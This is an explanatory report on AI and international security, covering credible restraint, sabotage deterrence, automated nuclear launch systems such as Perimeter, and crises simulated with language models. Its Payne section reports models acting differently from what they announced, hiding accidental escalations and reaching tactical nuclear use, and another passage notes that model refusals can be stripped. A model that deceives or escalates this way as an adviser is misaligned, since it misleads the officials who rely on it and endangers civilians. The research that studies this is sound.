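CSET's three case studies cover military AI, American promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' release of language models. Promoting democratic AI shows commitment to certain values, but it can alienate partners that don't share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

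The third case study concerns signals from companies. OpenAI published a detailed account of the risks of its GPT-4 model, but the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed its safety message. Anthropic delayed its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. The study treats this delay as an instalment cost, incurred to avoid encouraging a race.

Anthropic's later conduct shows why past restraint is an uncertain guide to future behavior. In early 2026 the company loosened its safety policy and promised only to match competitors' efforts, according to The Next Web. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet in April the company withheld its Mythos model from public release because it considered the model too powerful. A foreign government judging the company's type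 would have had to revise its estimate twice in a few months.

### Promising not to use overwhelming power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to dominate them or threaten their survival. A rival that expects a state to gain this ability soon might attack first to prevent it. Patell and Guest stress that nobody knows whether AI could provide such an advantage, but a rival's fear of it could be dangerous anyway.

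Their game has three steps, told here with Arland as the state that may gain the advantage:

1. Arland, which is privately either restrained or aggressive, sends a signal.
2. Borland sees the signal, then attacks or waits.
3. If Borland waits, Arland gains overwhelming power and either exploits Borland or leaves it alone.

Suppose peace is worth 0 to both states, an early war is worth −2 to each, and being exploited is worth −20 to Borland. Borland then waits only if it estimates the chance of being exploited at 10% or less. Arland gains from exploiting Borland if it is aggressive, but not if it is restrained.

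Arland now ties its hands with a public promise, and breaking it would lower Arland's payoff by 4. If an aggressive Arland would gain 3 from exploitation, breaking the promise would leave it 1 worse off, so it keeps the promise. Borland can then safely wait, even though it hasn't learned Arland's type. If Arland would gain 10 from exploitation, it would come out 6 ahead by breaking the promise, so the same penalty no longer reassures Borland.

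Patell and Guest call one cause of this failure the *power shift* problem. Arland's promise has to hold after Arland becomes powerful, when breaking it may bring a much larger gain and a smaller penalty. Other states may be unable to punish a dominant Arland, and a sum that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer.

They call the other difficulty the *type shift* problem. Leaders change, and the same leaders may want different things once they have enormous power. Suppose Borland is certain that Arland is restrained today, but there is a 3% chance each year that Arland's government turns aggressive. The cumulative chance is about 9% after three years and 11% after four. If Arland needs four years to build its AI, Borland attacks now. A penalty large enough to bind any future government would also solve this problem, but is hard to find.

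Sunk costs can reveal resolve, but here they cannot show that Arland is restrained. A restrained Arland would accept a sunk cost of up to 2 to avoid an early war, because it would lose 2 in that war. An aggressive Arland would accept up to 12, because it also expects to gain 10 from exploiting Borland later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

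Reducible costs can work if Arland recovers its payment only by showing restraint and the payment is at least as large as the gain from exploitation. In most versions of the game, these signals keep the peace by restraining both types of Arland, so Borland never learns which type it faces. A signal could reveal Arland's type only if an aggressive Arland would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused.

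It is also unclear how much a leader would suffer politically for breaking a promise of restraint. Voters may not object if their government gains by betraying a rival. Yoder reports that recent experiments suggested audiences would punish broken assurances, but the results did not replicate. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that did find such penalties could make assurances credible, but it examined damage to a state's reputation abroad, which would matter least to a state that no longer needed other countries.

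Reassurance is more likely to work if Borland has several doubts. Suppose Borland sees a 50% chance that overwhelming power is possible, a 50% chance that Arland would get it first, and a 50% chance that Arland would then exploit it. Borland therefore sees a 12.5% overall chance of being exploited, and it attacks. If reassurance measures cut the third probability to 30%, the overall chance falls to 7.5% and Borland waits. If Borland were certain of the first two points, the measures would have to cut the third probability to 10%. Borland may also need reassurance only until it catches up.

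### Ways to make the promise hold

Patell and Guest propose a set of measures for the United States and expect none of them to be enough alone.

| Measure | How it could help | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Renews assurances as leaders change | Private assurances are mostly cheap talk |
| Appointing officials known for restraint | Gives evidence about who would decide | Rivals may not notice, and power may change people |
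| More oversight of secret AI weapons programmes | Limits what a few officials can do unseen | May alert rivals that such weapons are coming |
| Consulting Congress before a first strike | Raises the political price of breaking the promise | The law might not cover a short attack without soldiers |
| Limits built into AI hardware | Keep AI systems from having the most threatening abilities | Could take years to develop, and general research could still produce weapons |
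| Weapons that work only in defence | Make a first strike difficult or impossible | Rivals would have to verify nearly the whole arsenal |
| Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike | Punishes a broken promise | A false alarm could be disastrous |

A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition. Covert action is another legal gap, because presidents can limit what they tell Congress about it.

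Another proposal is for American developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The aim is for their systems to refuse to help subjugate another state. But training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, and anyone with access to a model's internal settings can easily remove its refusals. A rival would also have to check that no secret model existed without the restriction, and that approved models wouldn't help build unrestricted successors.

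American policy has since moved in the opposite direction. In June 2026, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to keep such restrictions out of its military systems, which would weaken any American promise based on them.

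One proposal is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that Arland would lose by breaking its promise. Arland could keep many of its AI chips in a neutral country and use them remotely. If it attacked Borland, the neutral country could destroy them. Nobody would have to decide when to return the deposit, because Arland could use the chips while they remained abroad. But if Arland would gain 10 by exploiting Borland, the threat of losing chips worth 4 would not stop it, and few governments would put chips worth 10 beyond their control. A very powerful Arland might also seize the chips by force.

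Patell and Guest acknowledge that escrow, defensive-only weapons and automatic penalties are far outside normal policy, and that the United States seems very unlikely to accept them today. They think a credible promise would be difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would both gain overwhelming power and want to use it, so their optimism depends on rivals remaining uncertain.

### Threatening sabotage instead

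Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose relying on threats. They expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance through *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. If one state tried this, its rivals would sabotage the project, for instance with cyberattacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

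According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, rivals would have a reason to act even if they trusted the other government's intentions. That government could use a superintelligence to threaten them, but it could also lose control of it and endanger everyone. A promise of restraint addresses only the risk of deliberate threats.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against its critics and argues that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this argument overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. The game supports Hendrycks and Khoja if the gain from exploitation is larger than any available penalty, but not if Borland is unsure that Arland would ever gain such power.

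A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project needs to know how far the project has progressed. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this would be harder to observe than supporters of such threats acknowledge. *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, adds that it is unclear which developments should trigger sabotage and whether sabotage could stop a project. Public products are a poor guide to progress, since a developer may withhold its strongest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

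The arithmetic is the same as for punishing hidden attackers. If Borland sabotages 80% of real bids for dominance and 10% of harmless projects, it can deter a bid worth half of what Arland would lose from sabotage. But if one project in ten is a real bid, more than half of Borland's sabotage hits harmless projects, and their owners may retaliate. If Arland learns to hide its work and Borland catches only 40% of bids, Arland gains by making the bid.

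If Borland doubts that Arland is close to overwhelming power, it therefore has more reason to accept a promise and wait. But uncertainty about how close Arland is also makes Borland's threat of sabotage less of a deterrent, and makes any sabotage more likely to hit the wrong project.

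## Modelling threats and decisions handed to machines

Borland could sabotage an AI project and expect to survive the consequences. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is harder to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring a nuclear strike in return. Suppose Arland and Borland both have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. Arland occupies the river port and threatens a nuclear strike if Borland tries to take it back. If Borland tries anyway, Arland's president must either give up a port or risk losing her cities. Borland expects her to give up the port, so it ignores the threat.

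Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe a long dispute over whether nuclear threats ever work. Sceptics cite Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states with anything beyond self-defence. Even threats against countries without nuclear weapons are hard to believe, because using the weapons would carry heavy political, economic and social costs.

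### Leaving something to chance

A leader who can't credibly promise to start a nuclear war can still make one more likely, for instance by putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or letting junior commanders launch them. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The rival may then back down even if it is sure the leader doesn't want war.

Scholars compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other no choice but to swerve. But as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, a leader who puts missiles on alert can still back down, because somebody has to decide to launch them.

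A *delegated threat*, which a machine wholly or partly carries out, removes more of that choice. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Delegating a threat is an extreme form of tying hands, though people still have to build the machine, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it. An article in War on the Rocks sets out the argument that this might prevent war, because the more automatic the response, the less a rival gains by testing the other side's nerve.

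### What a delegated threat costs

Suppose the port is worth 10 to each state, and each would lose 100 if Arland launched a nuclear strike, since Borland would retaliate. Borland yields if it puts the chance of a strike above 10%, because its expected loss from a strike (the chance multiplied by 100) is then more than the port is worth.

If Arland's president would decide whether to carry out the threat, Borland puts the chance of it being carried out at 2% and retakes the port. If a machine would decide, Borland puts the chance at 20%, which is enough to make it yield. The chance is not higher because the machine might fail or someone might override it.

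The machine could also fire by mistake after Borland has yielded. A 1% chance of this false trigger would lower Arland's expected payoff by 1 in every crisis, even when the threat works.

| Arland's threat | Chance of a strike that Borland expects if it resists | Borland's choice | Real chance of a strike | Arland's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President decides | 2% | Resists | 2% | −2 |
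| Machine decides, and Borland knows | 20% | Yields | 1% | 9 |
| Machine decides, but is secret | 2% | Resists | 20% | −20 |
| Arland claims to have switched a machine on but has not, and Borland believes it | 20% | Yields | 0% | 10 |

In the second row, Arland is tempted because it gets the port at a 1% risk of catastrophe. Borland bears the same risk and gets nothing. If Arland took this risk in 20 crises, the chance of at least one accidental nuclear strike would be about 18%.

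The threat also fails if the machine is too unreliable. If Borland yields, it loses the port and is still exposed to a false trigger. When the chance of a false trigger is above 10%, Borland does better to resist, because yielding no longer reduces its risk enough to make up for losing the port.

Arland may also misjudge how much Borland cares about the port. If Borland values it at 25, Borland would resist the machine, and Arland would face a 20% chance of nuclear war. Announcing the machine is better for Arland than giving up the port only if Arland is at least 69% sure that Borland will yield.

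A secret machine is the worst choice in the table. It keeps the danger but can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. The best choice for Arland is a successful bluff, so an announcement alone gives Borland little reason to believe the machine is on. Borland should yield only if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that it is. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by testing the system where others can see it, or by making public and private statements. But a test might also show the rival how to disable the machine.

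### The Soviet Perimeter system

In 1985 the Soviet Union brought into service a system that was partly automatic and almost entirely secret. Its name was Perimeter, though some called it Dead Hand. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, describes it with the help of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who worked on it:

1. A high official switched the system on during a crisis.
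2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they found any, the system checked its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and no more signs of attack appeared for a while, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down.
4. If the links were dead, it gave the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.
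5. Those officers decided whether to launch. If they did, special missiles would fly over the country and radio the order to any surviving weapons.

In this account, the machine determined who could launch, but the decision to launch remained with people. Yarynich stressed that the officers "can" launch, and said that the high command had rejected earlier designs that needed no human. The officers were a doubtful safeguard. They would have been alone underground with evidence that their country had just been destroyed, and Yarynich couldn't say what he would have done in their place.

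Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, more cautiously says that the degree of the operators' autonomy is unknown. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a dangerous period after warning the adversary. This mode is the announced machine in the table. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way.

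The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although secrecy seems to make little sense for a deterrent. The chief Soviet arms negotiator of the time told Thompson that he had never learned of the system, and neither had George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency. Thompson's sources gave two reasons for the secrecy. Soviet officers feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether the warning was real.

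In the security dilemma, Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, reduces the second-strike disadvantage, *l*, which raises the limit below which a state will stay peaceful. It could therefore have made a frightened Soviet leader more patient even though Washington didn't know about it. But because it was secret, it could not discourage American planners from trying to kill the Soviet leadership, as a public system might have. The United States solved the same problem with airborne crews who had the authority to retaliate, and it told the Soviet Union about them.

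The claim about self-restraint comes mostly from people who worked on Soviet weapons and had reason to present the system favourably. But it fits the rest of the Soviet procedure, which relied on waiting for proof of an attack.

### An experiment with British politicians and voters

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys. Participants read a scenario in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

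The researchers varied whether a person or an AI would control the threatened launch. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second added that the AI was switched on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should cross it.

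| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Automation made the threat more credible | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Automation made people more willing to back down | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
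| Automation made an accident seem likelier | Yes, by over 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when a machine would respond, compared with 10.9% when Putin would. Still, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, perhaps because Britain has a treaty obligation to defend Estonia and some people thought Russia was bluffing. The second survey dropped the sentences stressing that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, which weakened the contrast between the two scenarios.

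The members of parliament were less willing to cross the line when a machine was in charge, even though they put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% in both versions. The port model therefore can't explain the difference by the chance of a strike. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians might also have found it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down.

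The accident figures are a problem for the theory. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a strike by about as much when NATO stayed behind the line as when it crossed. In the port model, backing down would then reduce the risk by no more than it would without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could persuade a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and Russia switches the machine off, but not if the machine stays on.

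The surveys also leave out the problem of bluffing, because participants learned from a trusted source that the machine was active. The sample of politicians was small, and each politician saw both versions, unlike the members of the public. None of them was in a real crisis, and the average member of parliament is not a nuclear expert. The experiment is reasonable evidence that automation could make some nuclear threats work better, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that the incentives to automate are "somewhat limited", because politicians did not find the automated threat more credible, and they don't recommend that any state build such a system.

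*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) points out that Perimeter was built for defence, whereas in the paper's scenario Russia uses automation to protect a conquest.

### The case for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own because it had less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones to about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes to respond. Missiles that are hard to detect could leave even less time, and could destroy the communications a president needs to give orders.

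Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives and thought each had serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, or place fast missiles near its rivals to push them into arms control. They also acknowledged that AI often fails, and that a machine can't learn nuclear war through practice, the way it can learn the board game Go.

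Their later article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), describes the system in more detail. In peacetime, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response without the president. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary. The system would pass on an assessment only if the results from several differently designed algorithms matched, and people would step in if the results differed.

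The strongest part of this proposal is thinking through the choices beforehand, which would help whoever gives the order and doesn't require automatic launch. A president may have less than ten minutes to decide and, according to Lowther and McGiffin, doesn't take part in the regular exercises. Automatic launch is harder to defend, because a real attack might resemble none of the scenarios, and the response planned for the closest one could be disastrous.

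Lowther (2019) himself described the reaction in 2019 as "mostly critical" in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an essay reposted by Reader Supported News, accepts that the time for a decision is shrinking but rejects the remedy. American policy still requires a human decision.

The objection that warning systems are too unreliable to justify a quick launch is much older than modern AI. In 1979 William Odom, an official on the White House national security staff, opposed launching missiles quickly on electronic warning. According to the National Security Archive, he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Sensors have improved since then, but a machine still can't train on real nuclear attacks between nuclear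 powers, because there haven't been any. Requiring several algorithms to agree would help only if they don't make the same mistakes.

The proposal also has an internal tension. The president has to respond within minutes only if too few American weapons would survive a first strike, and in that case the machine has to launch before anyone can be sure that the attack is real.

### Less time means fewer checks

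A simple way to model a shorter decision time is to reduce the number of checks a state can make before it acts. The American warning system shows how much those checks matter. When its sensors indicate a possible threat, four command centres hold a conference call. Around 1979, about 1,500 to 2,000 events a year led to the lowest of the three levels of call, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

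Suppose Borland has 1,750 such events a year, all of them harmless. Each check takes four minutes, wrongly flags 1% of harmless events as attacks and correctly flags 95% of real attacks. Borland retaliates only if every check flags the event.

| Time to decide | Checks | Mistaken retaliation | Real attacks that Borland answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 3 | Once in about 570 years | 86% |
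| 8 minutes | 2 | Once in about 6 years | 90% |
| 4 minutes | 1 | About 18 times a year | 95% |

In the table, losing four minutes makes a mistaken war about 100 times more likely. The error rates are invented, and most real events probably look much less like an attack than the events in the table do. The table also assumes that errors in the checks are independent.

The Soviet Union had a check that didn't depend on fast analysis. Podvig explains that Soviet leaders could respond to a warning with a *preliminary command*, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering one. This changes the usual story of the false satellite warning of September 1983. If Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had reported it as real, his superiors could have issued the preliminary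 command, but they would still have been expected to wait for explosions.

The Soviet Union could wait because it expected some of its weapons to survive. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig cautions that this provision may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and doesn't prove that Russia would act on a warning alone.

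### The fear of surprise attack

A short decision time also affects a state that has received no warning, because it strengthens what Schelling called the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*. In his example, this fear could make an armed householder and an armed burglar shoot each other.

Suppose each state's government could be any of 100 possible governments. Ten would attack regardless, and the others would attack only if they thought the chance of being attacked was high enough.

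| Type of government | Number | Attacks if the risk reaches: long warning | Attacks if the risk reaches: short warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | Always attacks | Always attacks |
| Very nervous | 15 | 12% | 8% |
| Nervous | 20 | 24% | 20% |
| Calm | 55 | 60% | 50% |

Shortening the warning time more than quadruples the risk of attack, even though no government becomes more aggressive. With a long warning time, the ten aggressive governments create a 10% risk, which isn't enough to make the very nervous ones attack. With a short warning time, 10% is enough for them, and the risk rises to 25%. That is enough to make the nervous governments attack too, which raises the risk to 45%. It stops there because the calm governments still hold back.

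AI could start this process without controlling any weapons. The World Economic Forum (2018) describes a surveillance system that combines drone feeds, satellite data and social media to locate a rival's forces. The rival could then fear a first strike even if the other state built the system only for defence.

### Escalation that nobody intended

In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), Johnson examines how a conventional war could become nuclear through inadvertent escalation. He defines this as one state crossing a threshold that it considers harmless but its rival considers significant. It differs from an accident, such as an unauthorised launch, because the state intends its action but misjudges how its rival will see it.

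Johnson builds on the work of the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to three causes: the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and offensive military plans. Johnson argues that AI could worsen all three. A conventional weapon guided by AI may threaten a rival's nuclear forces even if the state that owns it does not intend this. Faster operations leave less time to discover a misunderstanding. A state's dependence on digital systems also gives both sides a reason to strike first, since the state fears losing those systems and its rival wants to disable them.

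For example, Arland might disable a Borland data centre that directs conventional artillery. If the same data centre also processes warnings of nuclear attack, Borland may conclude that Arland is blinding it before a nuclear strike, and may put its own nuclear forces on alert. Arland thinks it has taken a small step in a conventional war, so it would see the alert as unprovoked.

Johnson's argument is about how escalation could happen, so a ministry can't use it to estimate how likely escalation is. But it does show that a ministry should add to its model a list of its own planned actions, with an estimate of how the rival would interpret each one. AI makes such a list harder to compile if neither state knows which of the other's computers serve nuclear forces.

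### Whether faster analysis gives leaders time to think

Many people hope that AI will relieve the pressure on leaders, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways it could help. Software could compare the heat signature of a suspected missile with those of known missiles, or recognise a faulty sensor, which matters because technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks.

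The model of checks supports this hope if Borland spends the time AI saves on extra checks and those checks use different evidence. If AI halves the time each check takes, Borland can make four checks in eight minutes instead of two. If its commanders use the faster analysis to launch sooner, they are no safer. Agahi also warns that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

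People may still make bad decisions even with more time and accurate facts. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war while people remain formally in charge. They worry about the speed and volume of information, and about *psychic numbing*, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

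In one experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would end the fighting sooner and save American troops. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Support for the strike was 31.6% in the first group and 27.6% in the second, although the death toll was 20 times higher.

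When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one dropped to 5.1%. But support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller strike, which now looked moderate. The models used so far can't produce this result, because they assume that adding an option hardly anyone wants won't make another option more attractive.

The experiment didn't involve AI or national leaders, so the link to AI is Slovic and Lin's argument rather than a finding. The link is plausible because the Pentagon's Agent Network already turns intelligence into lists of options for commanders. Even a system with no factual errors could make a nuclear strike more likely by listing a worse strike beside it. Testers would have to vary the list and watch what people choose, because checking the software's accuracy would not reveal this effect.

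## Checking the models against crises simulated with language models

Game-theoretic models assume that Arland and Borland draw conclusions from evidence, expect each other to do the same, and choose whatever serves them best. Researchers can check whether language models playing the leaders behave this way by running them through the same crisis 20 times, which is impossible with real governments. They can also require each player to write down its predictions before it acts.

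The results are most useful for judging AI advisers. If Borland's staff consult a language model, how it behaves in simulated crises is fairly direct evidence of the advice they would get. Using the same results to predict what Borland's president would do requires also assuming that presidents behave like language models.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models lead rival nuclear powers through a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each turn had three phases:

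1. **Reflection.** Each model assessed the situation, how far it could trust its rival, and its own skill at judging such things.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the rival's next act and gave its confidence in the prediction.
3. **Decision.** It announced what it intended to do, then chose what it would actually do. The two could differ.

Both states moved at the same time. They had 30 options: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten nuclear ones. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres, but the models were given only descriptions. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with an option up to three steps higher. Only the model whose choice had been replaced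 was told that this was an accident.

Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The win counts below exclude games between copies of the same model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Acts that went well beyond it | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
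| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

An act counted as a match if it was within 50 points of the announcement. This test is loose at the lower end of the scale, where a model could announce sanctions (30) and order a ground offensive (70), and the two would still match. The forecast errors are also hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. Eighty points separate recalling an ambassador from bombing targets deep inside the rival's territory, but near the top of the scale 80 points is less than one step.

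Claude's deception varied with the level of escalation. Its low-level steps matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its acts in the middle of the scale, which included nuclear threats, went further than announced. Payne found that its rivals failed to adapt, although they could see its last five announcements and acts.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under a deadline. Its median highest act rose from 175 on the escalation scale (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (among the final threats before all-out war). In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later turn in which to recover, and won with a tactical nuclear strike. Rivals had learned to expect restraint from it, but game theory can explain the change, because a reputation for restraint has no value on the last turn. However, the games with deadlines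 also had more alarming briefings, including one that threatened the leaders with execution if they lost, and Payne acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the briefings.

Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The count covers every option from 450 upwards, including two that only threaten a strategic strike, so the share of games with an actual nuclear explosion may be somewhat lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a lesser nuclear act by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

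Rivals eased off after only 27% of 285 conditional threats and 25% of 268 nuclear-level acts. For acts at the level of tactical use, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often rivals eased off when nobody had threatened them. Threats helped if that rate was 15%, for example, but did harm if it was 40%. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often failed to carry them out, so the 27% mostly reflects how rivals treated one unreliable player.

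Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, and Payne found that the rivals interpreted accidents as deliberate. This resembles the conflict trap in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, except that here the state whose act went wrong knew about the error and could have explained it. Staying silent may still have been sensible, because the rival would have had little reason to believe an explanation that an aggressor would also give.

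### Schelling, Kahn and Jervis

Payne finds support for Schelling in the way the models managed their credibility. Gemini, for example, described its own unpredictability as a tool for frightening rivals. But Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also treated each other's statements as credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns. Each pair played only one game, so we can't tell which result is typical.

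The test of Schelling's ideas is also narrower than it looks. According to Payne's description of the phases, a rival saw an announcement only after both states had moved. An announcement could therefore build a reputation but not influence the rival's choice that turn. Announcements also cost nothing to send, so we can learn little about costly signals from these games.

In 1965, the Cold War nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Payne's models wrote about rungs, treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct step, and tried to show that they would escalate further than their rivals. This only weakly supports Kahn's description, because Payne had arranged the options as a ladder and the prompts mentioned "escalation control". More surprisingly, the models readily used tactical nuclear weapons, though they rarely chose all-out nuclear war.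 No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

The evidence for Jervis's theory is mixed. GPT-5.2 tended to expect rivals to be as restrained as itself, but their actions were on average 43 points more escalatory than it forecast. In one game, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and held back. In another, it recognised a spiral but escalated anyway. The same crisis over an alliance produced a fast spiral between Claude and Gemini but none between two copies of GPT-5.2. Payne sees this as a challenge to theories in which circumstances drive escalation, but it is consistent with the security dilemma, whose outcome depends on the players' types as well as their fears.

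In one scenario, which came close to a security dilemma, the briefing warned that the rival was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4 of one game. In another game, Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions because the intelligence was only moderately reliable. Borland would reason the same way if it discounted an alarm because of its software's false alarm rate.

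Payne draws heavily on the roughly 780,000 words of reasons the models gave, but it is uncertain whether those reasons caused their choices. Claude's stated refusal to go beyond threatening cities matched its conduct. In the open-ended games, however, GPT-5.2 often described a growing danger accurately and then did little about it.

### How the rules rewarded escalation

After each turn, the state that had gone higher on the scale gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A state could therefore win by launching an all-out nuclear strike if the other did not. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both states chose all-out war on the same turn. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but territory usually decided the winner. The models received the outcome of every earlier turn, so they could learn that escalation gained territory.

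In the security dilemma, these rules amount to raising the first-strike advantage, *g*, above 1, so that attacking a peaceful rival is better than peace. A model that escalates under such rules may just be playing well, so its escalation is weak evidence about whether two states that both prefer peace would fight out of fear. The rules also help explain why no model made a concession, since conceding meant losing territory and the briefings described defeat as disastrous.

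The models all played under the same rules, so the rules can't explain the differences between them. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 restrained until it faced certain defeat, but outsiders can't check this.

### Changing the goals, the prompts and the menu

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already warned about escalation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They simulated eight nations over 14 days, with the same language model playing all eight. Each day, every nation could choose up to three of 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and could also send messages. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times.

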